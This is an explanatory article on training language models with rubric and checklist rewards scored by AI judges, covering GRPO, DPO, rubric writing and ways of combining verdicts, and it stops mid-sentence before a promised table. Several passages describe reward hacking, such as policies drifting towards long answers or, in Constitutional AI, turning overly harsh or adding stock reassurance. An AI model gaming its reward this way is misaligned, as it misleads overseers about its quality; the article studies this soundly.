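# Rubric and Checklist Rewards Scored by AI Judges

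## Why open-ended tasks need a different reward

Researchers use rubric rewards to train language models on tasks whose results no program can check. A rubric is a set of written criteria for a good response to a prompt, usually with a weight on each. A second language model, the judge, gives a verdict on each criterion, and training increases the reward formed by combining these verdicts. *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, lists medical question answering, research reports, professional reasoning and the work of tool-using AI agents among the areas where researchers now use rubrics.

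### One question, many good answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released about 20,000 medical prompts, each with a rubric. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic). His base deficit, a measure of how much alkali he lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The usual formula multiplies the base deficit by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. But the reference answer is about 150 mEq, because rapid overcorrection is risky and doctors normally start with a partial dose.

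Suppose a program marked responses by searching for "150 mEq". It would fail a response that recommended 100 to 150 mEq followed by another blood test, which a doctor might well accept. It would pass a response that gave the figure with no explanation, or one that mentioned 150 mEq but rejected it in favour of the full 780. Comparing the wording with a reference answer is not much better. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, cameronrwolfe points out that these metrics tend to correlate poorly with human preferences, because a response can differ from the reference without being bad.

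The rubric for this prompt has seven criteria, and very different responses can score well on it. Applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 mEq over four hours earn 5 points each. Explaining why the first dose is only partial earns 4, showing the calculation and using the patient's own values earn 3 each, and interpreting the base deficit earns 2. A response loses a point if it gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

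### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method requires a score for each response but no example answer to imitate.

For some tasks, an exact check makes the reward easy to compute. This verifiable reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines its reward this way. Such checks are hard to fool, which has let developers run long training on mathematics and programming, but there is no such check for the bicarbonate question.

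Much of the work on rubrics uses a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Each response gets a reward. The method then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

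$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the response's advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't indicate which sentence led to the reward. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training limits the size of each update and penalizes drifting from a reference copy of the model.

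If four responses to the bicarbonate question receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small differences up to the size of large ones. Only differences within the group matter, so if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

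The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with exact checks, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards produces larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers therefore drop the division, though this weakens the signal from hard questions that only a few responses solve. With a judge, the division may also enlarge small score differences that are mistakes, whereas a small difference under an exact check is real.

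### Comparisons and overall marks

Before rubrics, the standard approach to open-ended tasks was to show people two responses, ask which they preferred, and train a second model to predict the choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form of this preference reward model. The model gives each response a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score higher, again with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

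Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. It starts from a mathematical fact: for any reward, the policy that does best under the drift penalty has a known form. Turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

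$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_{+} - s_{-}), \qquad \text{where } s = \beta \log \frac{p}{p_0}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and $p_0$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. $s$ is $s_{+}$ for the chosen response and $s_{-}$ for the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference model. Each step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss doesn't depend on who chose between the responses, so a rubric total can make the choice instead of a person, and rubrics can be used with DPO as well as GRPO.

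A preference label records which response was preferred, but not why. If a doctor prefers one answer to the bicarbonate question, the label doesn't show whether the dose, the explanation or the tone decided it, and the reward model has to infer the reason from many thousands of other comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to overfit to superficial features, such as response length, formatting quirks and the biases of particular annotators.

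A cheaper option is to drop the human comparisons and ask a judge for one overall score from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues used as one of their baselines. The score is quick to get but hard to interpret, since a 7 could mean that the dose is right but poorly explained, or that the explanation is good but the dose is wrong. According to cameronrwolfe, judges also tend to favour longer responses and responses they wrote themselves, and to use only a few values of the scale. This last habit is especially a problem under GRPO, because the policy learns nothing from a group of sixteen responses that all get a 7.

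Any imperfect reward leaves room for reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure, or even while making it worse. This doesn't require intent, because training reinforces whatever scored well. If longer answers score higher even when the extra length adds nothing, the policy drifts towards long answers.

### From shared rules to a rubric for each prompt

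Splitting quality into written criteria is an older idea than rubric rewards. The systems that introduced it are no longer current, but the differences between them still explain much about today's method.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good conduct for DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow into 23 short rules, such as bans on threatening statements and financial advice. Human raters received one rule at a time, tried to get the model to break it, and recorded whether it had. The team used these records to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule, and added its scores to those of a preference reward model. Training on preferences alone made raters like the responses much more, but the model also broke the rules more often. Including the rule scores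 reduced violations.

Later that year Anthropic replaced the human labels for harm with a model's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each pair of responses, and had a language model choose the response that fitted the principle better. They trained a preference reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. In an earlier stage, a model criticised its own responses using randomly drawn principles and rewrote them, and the team trained the starting policy on the rewrites. The reward in reinforcement learning was a single score that blended the principles, with no separate verdict on each. The paper also contains an early case of reward hacking. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

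Checklists first spread as a means of evaluation. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. For example, an instruction to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary, yields eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. Three experts marked responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Their agreement about which of two models had done better, corrected for chance, was 0.284 with the single scores and 0.532 with the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain is large, but the sample was small and the agreement is still only moderate. GPT-4 answered the same questions for about $19, against $1,416 for the experts, and matched their majority answer 89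 percent of the time. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, class TICK, a similar checklist method from 2024, as "atomic", their term for rubrics that reduce every criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition.

HealthBench applied the approach to medicine. OpenAI launched it in May 2025, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria. A language model generated most of the conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) puts the median at 11 criteria per conversation and names GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*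 (2026) explains that each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things a response should not do, and that the judge decides separately whether each one is met.

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, on matters such as when to send someone to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later analysed the 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements that physicians made on these criteria. Most HealthBench criteria, however, are specific to one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, and 85 percent of the 41,180 criteria were of this kind.

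Specific criteria reduce what the judge has to know. A judge applying a generic criterion such as "contains correct information" has to work out the right dose, but it only has to compare the response with the criterion if the rubric says "recommend about 150 mEq over four hours." Whoever writes the rubric has to supply the medical knowledge instead. Each new prompt also needs a new rubric, whereas Sparrow's rule against financial advice applies to every conversation. HealthBench relied on physicians to write its rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rubrics for their medical prompts from reference answers.

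The same paper took prompt-specific rubrics from evaluation and used their scores directly as rewards in GRPO training. A verifiable reward is then a special case, a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, a judge that takes each criterion separately gives 120 verdicts per prompt, or about 2.4 million in one pass through 20,000 prompts. That is about forty times the number of judgements the physicians made on HealthBench's consensus criteria, so in practice the judge has to be a model. Wrong verdicts are also more serious in training than on a benchmark, because they change the model itself rather than just misstating its score.

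### The argument in four premises

The papers on rubric rewards rarely set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the case for the method depends on four claims.

**The first premise is that quality can be written down as criteria.** That means someone can list, for a given prompt, everything important that makes a response good or bad. This is more plausible for the hotel reviews, where the instruction already states most of the requirements, than for the acidosis patient, where the rubric writer has to know that the textbook formula gives too large a first dose.

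**The second premise is that a judge decides one criterion more reliably than overall quality.** Different judges, or one judge on different days, should give the same verdict more often when asked "Does the response recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours?" than when asked "How good is this response, from 1 to 10?" The premise holds even if the judge makes mistakes on single criteria, as long as they are fewer or smaller than the mistakes it would make when giving an overall mark.

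**Premise 3. The combined verdicts rank better responses higher.** GRPO uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a rubric that is equally too strict or too lenient with all of them does no harm. But the rubric must score the better response higher, and correct verdicts on each criterion don't guarantee that. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that applies the formula (5 points), shows its working (3), uses the patient's values (3) and interprets the base deficit (2), but then recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning (−1), scores 12. A better response, which recommends 150 mEq (5) and explains why (4) but shows no arithmetic, scores 9. A strict judge might withhold the first response's 3 points for working, because that criterion also mentions the adjusted dose, and the two would then tie. Gunjal and colleagues trained with one fixed weight per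 category of criterion instead of these point values, but any set of weights must still rank the better response higher.

**Premise 4: The first three premises still hold when a model is trained to raise the score.** They could be true of every response a model writes today but fail for the responses it writes after a thousand updates. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, including wording the judge wrongly accepts and faults that no criterion mentions. Checking the judge against physicians on a fixed set of responses can't settle this premise, because the responses that would test it don't exist until training produces them.

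## What a criterion is and how rubrics are written

Formally, a criterion is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the response meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't. "Is a good answer" fits that definition, so the first premise, that people can write quality down as criteria, is trivially true unless we define a criterion more strictly.

### What makes a criterion usable

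*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating rubrics automatically. Every prompt that asks a model for criteria includes the same style guide: a criterion should have an explicit pass condition, contain everything the judge needs, test one thing, and make sense without the other criteria.

The guide has to be strict because the judge sees only the response and one criterion, not even the original prompt. "Mentions the male lead actor" of the film *Dune: Part One* is a bad criterion because the judge would have to know who that is, so the improved version names Timothée Chalamet. A criterion that gives credit for any actor in *The Princess Bride* has to list the cast, and the guide's version lists eighteen names. No criterion can depend on whether a link works, because the judge has no internet access.

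In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) add tests that concern the task more than the wording. In their system, ReVeR, one model writes rubrics and another judges responses. They instruct the rubric writer to keep a criterion only if a competent reader could derive it from the instruction or the type of task, very different good responses could meet it, and it would still be useful for unseen responses. Each criterion should also capture a real success or failure that no other criterion covers.

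These two sets of advice conflict over whether a criterion should state the fact being checked. Tkachenko and colleagues say it should. Liu and Wang tell their rubric writer to leave out the correct answer unless the user supplied it, which is sensible for a writer that has no reference answer and may be wrong. On the bicarbonate question, the judge would then have to work out the right dose.

### Hard cases

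A judge can assess the criterion "the response is well organised" from the response alone, but two sensible judges could disagree. Liu and Wang require the rubric writer to tie words like "clear" or "professional" to something observable, so "a professional tone" becomes an analytical tone without "I" or exclamation marks. Similarly, "well organised" might become "puts the steps in a numbered list". Judges would agree on that more often, but it would fail a well-organised answer in plain paragraphs and pass a muddled list. Experts often keep the vague version. RubricBench, a benchmark of response pairs with human preferences and expert rubrics, includes the prompt "how to drink water", and one of the expert criteria for it is a clear step-by-step structure. Scoring organisation by degree is probably better than scoring it as a yes or no.

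"Uses the most up-to-date information" is worse, because a judge can't check it from the response alone. The judge's training data ends at some date, so it may mark more recent facts as wrong. Including a date in the criterion helps. One of the example criteria in the Rubricon guide is that the response says the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved GLP-1 drugs (a class used for diabetes and weight loss) for migraine as of October 2024. A judge can check that, but if the agency later approved such a drug, a response that reported only the approval would fail, and training would favour the outdated answer.

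Joining conditions in one criterion is a problem because a response that meets only some of them earns nothing. If a criterion requires both the Greek alphabet and the statement that it has 24 letters, a response that gives only the alphabet scores zero, so the guide splits the criterion in two. It keeps the latitude and longitude of Tokyo's Imperial Palace together, since neither is much use alone. The bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues breaks this rule. One 3-point criterion requires the patient's weight and his pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values, although the formula uses only the weight and the base deficit. A strict judge would withhold all 3 points from a correct calculation that didn't repeat the other numbers.

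### Requirements, qualities and things to avoid

*OpenRubrics*, a large collection of generated rubrics by Liu, Xu and colleagues, separates hard rules, which are explicit constraints in the prompt, from principles, which are implicit qualities such as sound reasoning. ReVeR uses the same division and scores each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100. One of its examples is an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs about a detective named Jasper, all in lowercase, with the second paragraph starting with his name. That gives four hard rules, plus a principle that the paragraphs should form a coherent piece of writing.

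An important requirement isn't necessarily a hard rule, and "maybe include" in an instruction doesn't create one. The label "hard rule" also doesn't determine how a requirement is checked. For example, "Recommends locations in Fort Worth" is a hard rule, but a judge has to read the response to decide whether it is met.

Most criteria are presence criteria. Absence criteria are weak in that a response that says almost nothing meets them. In their style guide, Tkachenko and colleagues recommend "Does not ..." criteria for likely mistakes, but in a later step they have a model remove criteria that an evasive answer would pass, except for necessary safety checks. One of their bad examples for that step is "Does not fabricate data", which they suggest replacing with a requirement that the response calculate with the values in the prompt.

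One of their worked cases shows an absence criterion making a rubric worse. A user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who ate peanuts and whose throat is swelling. The generated rubric at first ranked a response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 above one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the physicians' rubric did. Then the method added four criteria, one of them against stating with certainty that the condition is or isn't anaphylaxis. Claude's response failed that criterion because it said the condition was anaphylaxis, while Gemini's passed because it said it "could be", and the ranking reversed. None of the physicians' criteria for this prompt concerned diagnostic certainty. The removal step later dropped the criterion and six others, and the original ranking returned.

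Judges can also misapply criteria that contain an "if". One criterion said that if the response mentions whether lidocaine is an essential medicine, it should do so correctly. The judge failed a response that never raised the subject.

Negative points can also cause confusion. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric writer to start each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give it −1 or −2 points. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault, so a response that matches it should lose a point. But a chemistry rubric from the same project gives −1 to a pitfall saying that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. Read literally, this takes a point from a response that avoids the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues say that for training they phrased pitfalls positively and gave credit for avoiding them. They also suspect that models write weak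 pitfalls because writing a good one requires knowing which mistakes a respondent is likely to make.

The same paper compared prompt-specific rubrics with a fixed list of four general principles: the response is correct, complete, concise and useful. These principles are reasonable, but they leave out what a particular patient or problem requires, and the policy trained on them did worse.

### Where criteria come from

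**Experts** are the obvious source of rubrics, but an expensive one. HealthBench used physicians. Expert rubrics also have flaws. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry tasks of ProfBench, a benchmark with expert rubrics for professional work, because some criteria were vague or hedged and the demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. They also found that the answers physicians wrote for HealthBench didn't score highly on its rubrics, which physicians had also written. Perhaps physicians list more when asked what a good answer contains than they would include in their own answers.

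Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write each rubric from the question and a reference answer. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title and a one-sentence description. Essential criteria cover what a response must have to be valid, and are worth 5 points. Important criteria are worth 3 or 4 points, Optional criteria 1 or 2, and Pitfall criteria have negative points. In the medical set, 31 percent of the criteria are Essential, 34 percent Important, 22 percent Optional and 13 percent Pitfall. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so most are close to the minimum length.

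The reference answer sometimes contributes little to the rubric. In the chemistry example, it says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, and just one of the seven criteria restates this. The model that wrote the rubric drew the other six from the question and its own knowledge. One of them awards 4 points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question. A detailed reference answer can instead make the rubric too narrow. When Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria, the new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices.

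Rubrics can be written by contrasting better and worse responses. To build OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues showed a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, or a longer ranked list of responses, and asked for criteria that explain the preference. The same model then judged the pair using the new rubric, and they kept the rubric only if its judgment matched the original preference. They then trained a smaller model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone.

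In their example, the task is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The rubric has a hard rule that the response must be a negative form of the sentence, and a principle that it should "preserve the original meaning and intent of the sentence while negating it". The principle is clear to anyone who has seen the two responses, but without them it is close to a contradiction.

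**Large-scale generation.** RubricHub, a dataset that Li and colleagues released in 2026, has about 110,000 entries. Liu and Wang classify its rubrics as written from a reference response, while Tkachenko and colleagues describe it as combining criteria from several models and comparing high-quality responses, so it mixes the two previous approaches. Pooling several writers' criteria seems to help with coverage, but it makes rubrics longer. When Tkachenko and colleagues simply merged five draft rubrics for each task, agreement with expert rubrics improved, but the average rubric grew from about 21 criteria to 103.

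ReVeR's writer works from the instruction alone. Before writing criteria, it reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would take for granted, and how a response could fail while looking relevant. Liu and Wang trained it to imitate a stronger model, which wrote a rubric without seeing any response and then judged two responses separately. They kept the example if the response that people preferred scored higher, which left 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. Human preferences were therefore used only to filter rubrics that had already been written. The rubrics are short, with 4.9 criteria on average.

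### What a comparison of responses can miss

Liu and Wang's main objection to drawing criteria from responses is that comparing responses reveals only their differences. If all the sampled responses meet a requirement, or all of them fail it, the comparison won't reveal it.

A prompt in RubricBench asks for a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation, and requires the answer to contain the letter p at least 15 times. One response contains 16 p's and the other 13, but neither names a college. Comparing the responses could easily lead to a criterion about the letter p, but it doesn't show that the answer should name a college, which the user asked for and the expert rubric requires.

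The case for keeping criteria that every response currently meets or fails is stronger for training than for ranking a fixed set of responses, because the policy changes during training. If it starts to break a requirement that every response used to meet, only a criterion already in the rubric can lower the reward. Similarly, if one response finally meets a requirement that all others have failed, only a criterion already in the rubric can reward it. Until such a change occurs, leaving these criteria out may do no harm under GRPO, since a criterion that every response in a group meets creates no difference between their rewards. Tkachenko and colleagues advise against basic criteria that any existing model would pass, because each one costs money to judge and adds some noise.

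Liu and Wang's own results support a somewhat different complaint, that writers trained on contrasts mainly add criteria experts didn't ask for and miss only slightly more requirements than ReVeR does. They compared generated criteria with RubricBench's expert rubrics, using a model to judge whether two criteria meant the same thing. ReVeR's recall, the share of expert criteria that its rubrics cover, was 31.1 percent on chat prompts and 47.2 percent on instruction-following prompts, only 2.2 and 3.4 points above the better of two writers trained on contrasts. Its lead in precision, the share of generated criteria that match an expert one, was 13.3 and 16.4 points.

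For example, one user writes only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", and the experts want the response to ask for the interest rate. One of the writers trained on contrasts produced a hard rule that the response multiply the annual amount by the number of years, although the user had mentioned no annual amount. ReVeR's rubric had a hard rule that the response either ask for the missing figures or state its assumptions. The comparison is not entirely fair because the writers also differ in base models and training data, and the experts worked from the instruction alone, as ReVeR does.

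### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Rubrics written from the instruction alone can also make a judge less accurate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o picked the better response in 55.6 percent of pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9 percent with rubrics it had written from the instruction alone, which is worse than guessing.

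| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| After splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| After splitting and filtering, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

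Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may explain part of it, because a response wins only if its total is strictly higher, and a few broad criteria will often give two competent responses the same total. Sample responses greatly raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, but in the other three columns the rubrics still did slightly worse than no rubric.

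Their remedy, recursive rubric decomposition, starts from a bound on the probability of ranking two responses wrongly. In simplified form it is:

$$P(\text{wrong ranking}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\mu_k\right)^2}{V}\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\mu_k$ is its edge, or how strongly its verdicts favor the better response. $V$ is the variance of the weighted errors. Ten equally weighted criteria with the same edge and independent errors make the fraction ten times as large as a single criterion would. Ten rewordings of one criterion leave it unchanged, because they all have the same errors. A criterion with a negative edge makes things worse. The bound assumes that every edge is positive, so the method has to find and remove criteria whose edge isn't.

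In practice, the method works like this:

1. A model drafts a rubric after seeing the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter discards any new criterion that favours the response of a much weaker model over GPT-4o's, and any that largely repeats an existing one.
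4. The splitting and filtering go on until the method has rejected 15 proposals.

The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With equal weights, the judge using the longer rubric beat the judge without a rubric in all four columns. Weights that discount overlapping criteria added another 2 to 4 points.

Accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the sample responses. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 57.4 percent when the samples came only from GPT-4o, hardly better than with no rubric, and 66.6 percent when they came only from Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's samples more often contained the right answer, which the rubric writer could then put into a criterion. If so, much of the gain on these questions comes from having something close to a reference answer,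 and splitting criteria is not enough without one.

### Two ways of agreeing with people

Researchers mostly judge a rubric by whether its scores agree with human preferences or whether it resembles one that experts would write. Tkachenko and colleagues tested several generated rubrics both ways. To compare them with expert rubrics, they scored eight responses to each task with both the generated rubric and the expert one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

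The comparison also included Rubricon, which starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria. In the most effective step, a model writes the worst plausible response that still meets every criterion. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists that response's faults, and the method turns them into new criteria. This can reveal a requirement that none of the sampled responses broke. The final step removes misleading criteria, including those that evasive answers meet.

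Rubricon had the highest average correlation with expert rankings, but at 0.428 the agreement was only moderate. Recursive decomposition averaged 0.393. The methods performed similarly on the preference test, which used RubricBench pairs with a clear difference in score. Rubricon's rubrics picked the preferred response 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for recursive decomposition and 57.5 percent for the OpenRubrics writer. The gap was much larger on PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, where the correlation with expert rankings was 0.497 for recursive decomposition and 0.071 for the OpenRubrics writer. That comparison favours recursive decomposition, which had sample responses and an expert's reasoning to work from, while the OpenRubrics writer had only the prompt. When another trained writer received the same extra material, its correlation on PRBench rose from 0.226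 to 0.353.

Liu and Wang found that rubrics can become more accurate at picking the preferred response while agreeing less with expert rubrics. They first trained ReVeR's rubric writer to imitate a stronger model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A rubric earned a reward of 1 if it scored the preferred response higher than the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. This further training raised average accuracy over eleven sets of preference pairs from 68.1 to 69.1 percent. But agreement with expert rubrics, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction following.

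Ties explain much of the change. Two responses that both meet every hard rule can easily tie, and the writer gets no reward for a tie. A principle scored from 0 to 100 nearly always separates them. The writer therefore wrote more principles, and the share of hard rules on instruction-following prompts fell from 66.1 to 52.5 percent. The criteria also became more general, and on chat prompts the share containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9 to 7.2 percent.

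Some of the fall in agreement may come from how the criteria were matched. For "how to drink water", the retrained writer produced a criterion about "posture, swallowing rhythm, breath control". This is arguably on topic, but the matching model didn't count it as equivalent to the experts' request for practical details. The experts also took the question to be about healthy drinking habits, which neither version of the writer did.

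Wording can't explain all of it, though. The instruction-following rubrics often lacked plain, checkable criteria that experts had included, such as writing entirely in Spanish, using only capital letters, or following the five-line form of a limerick. If both responses in a preference pair meet such a demand, the rubric writer gets no reward for including it. A policy trained on the resulting rubric could then answer in English when the prompt asked for Spanish, without penalty, unless another criterion covered the language.

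## Turning many verdicts into one reward

A judge using a rubric produces a list of verdicts for each response, but GRPO needs a single number. The third premise, that better responses get higher combined scores, can fail when the verdicts are combined, even if the rubric is complete and every verdict is correct.

### The weighted sum

The usual method adds up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divides by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

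$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Their weights are 1.0 for an Essential criterion, 0.7 for an Important one, 0.3 for an Optional one and 0.9 for a Pitfall. A response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

Other rubrics describe faults directly and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle both kinds in one formula:

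$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the description fits the response, so a response gets credit for each fault it doesn't have. Subtracting points for each fault instead would lower every response's total by the same amount, the combined weight of all the faults, so GRPO would train the policy identically either way.

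The category weights don't fully fix the bicarbonate rubric. With the original points, the dangerous response, which recommended the full 780 mEq, beat the safer one by 12 to 9. With the category weights, it still scores slightly higher, 2.7 to 2.6 out of 5.3. The gap narrows mainly because avoiding the pitfall is now worth almost as much as an Essential item.

### How lesser items outweigh an essential one

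To illustrate the problem, suppose a smaller rubric has one Essential item, two Important items, one Optional item and one Pitfall, with a total weight of 3.6, and the policy generates four responses.

| Response | Criteria met | Score | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Essential, Optional, Pitfall avoided | 2.2/3.6 = 0.61 | −0.16 |
| B | All except the Essential item | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 | +0.27 |
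| C | All five | 3.6/3.6 = 1.00 | +1.34 |
| D | Essential only | 1.0/3.6 = 0.28 | −1.45 |

Training makes B more likely and A less likely, although only A contains the essential fact. B meets two Important items that A misses, and together they are worth 1.4, more than the Essential item's 1.0. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric writer that a response without an Essential item is invalid, but in the weighted sum it loses only 1.0. The Essential item would have to weigh more than 2.6, the total of the other four, for a response with the essential fact to always beat one without it.

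This kind of compensation may sometimes be reasonable. A model chose the labels, and it marked an average of more than two criteria per medical rubric as Essential. A response that misses one Essential criterion but does everything else well may be better than one that states only the required facts.

### Rules that limit compensation

The strictest alternative gives a reward of 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this the default for training models to follow complex instructions. It suits that task because a user who asks for under 100 words in Spanish has little use for 90 words in English.

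In the example, only C earns the reward. A, B and D all get 0, so the policy learns nothing about how they compare. Applying the rule only to the Essential item would discourage B, but it would reinforce D, which has only the essential fact, as strongly as the complete answer.

All-or-nothing rewards also need a policy that sometimes succeeds. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried them in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, these models met all the required criteria on 8 to 18 percent of the prompts in a dataset of questions about images, and got a perfect score on only 2 to 4 percent of the HealthBench prompts. So in most groups, every response probably got 0. After training, the policies scored within 0.2 points of where they started. All-or-nothing scoring worked better than partial credit for He and colleagues, but they were training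 Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model.

Wrong verdicts also do more harm under this rule. If a judge wrongly fails 3 percent of met criteria, a response that meets all eight criteria in a rubric loses its whole reward about 22 percent of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same errors would usually remove only part of the reward.

ReVeR's rule is lexicographic, meaning that it compares responses on hard rules first and looks at graded qualities only if they tie. Liu and Wang fit this into one number:

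$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets, and $\bar p$ is its average score on the principles, out of 100. The second term can't exceed 100/101, so a perfect score on the principles never makes up for one broken hard rule. For the prompt that required at least 15 p's, the first response met three hard rules and averaged about 10 on the principles, for a reward of 3.10. The second met two hard rules and averaged 0 on the principles, for a reward of 2.00.

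To apply this rule to the example, treat the Essential item as the only hard rule and the other four as principles that score 0 or 100. The scores are then 1.50 for A, 0.99 for B, 1.99 for C and 1.00 for D. These are the advantages under each rule:

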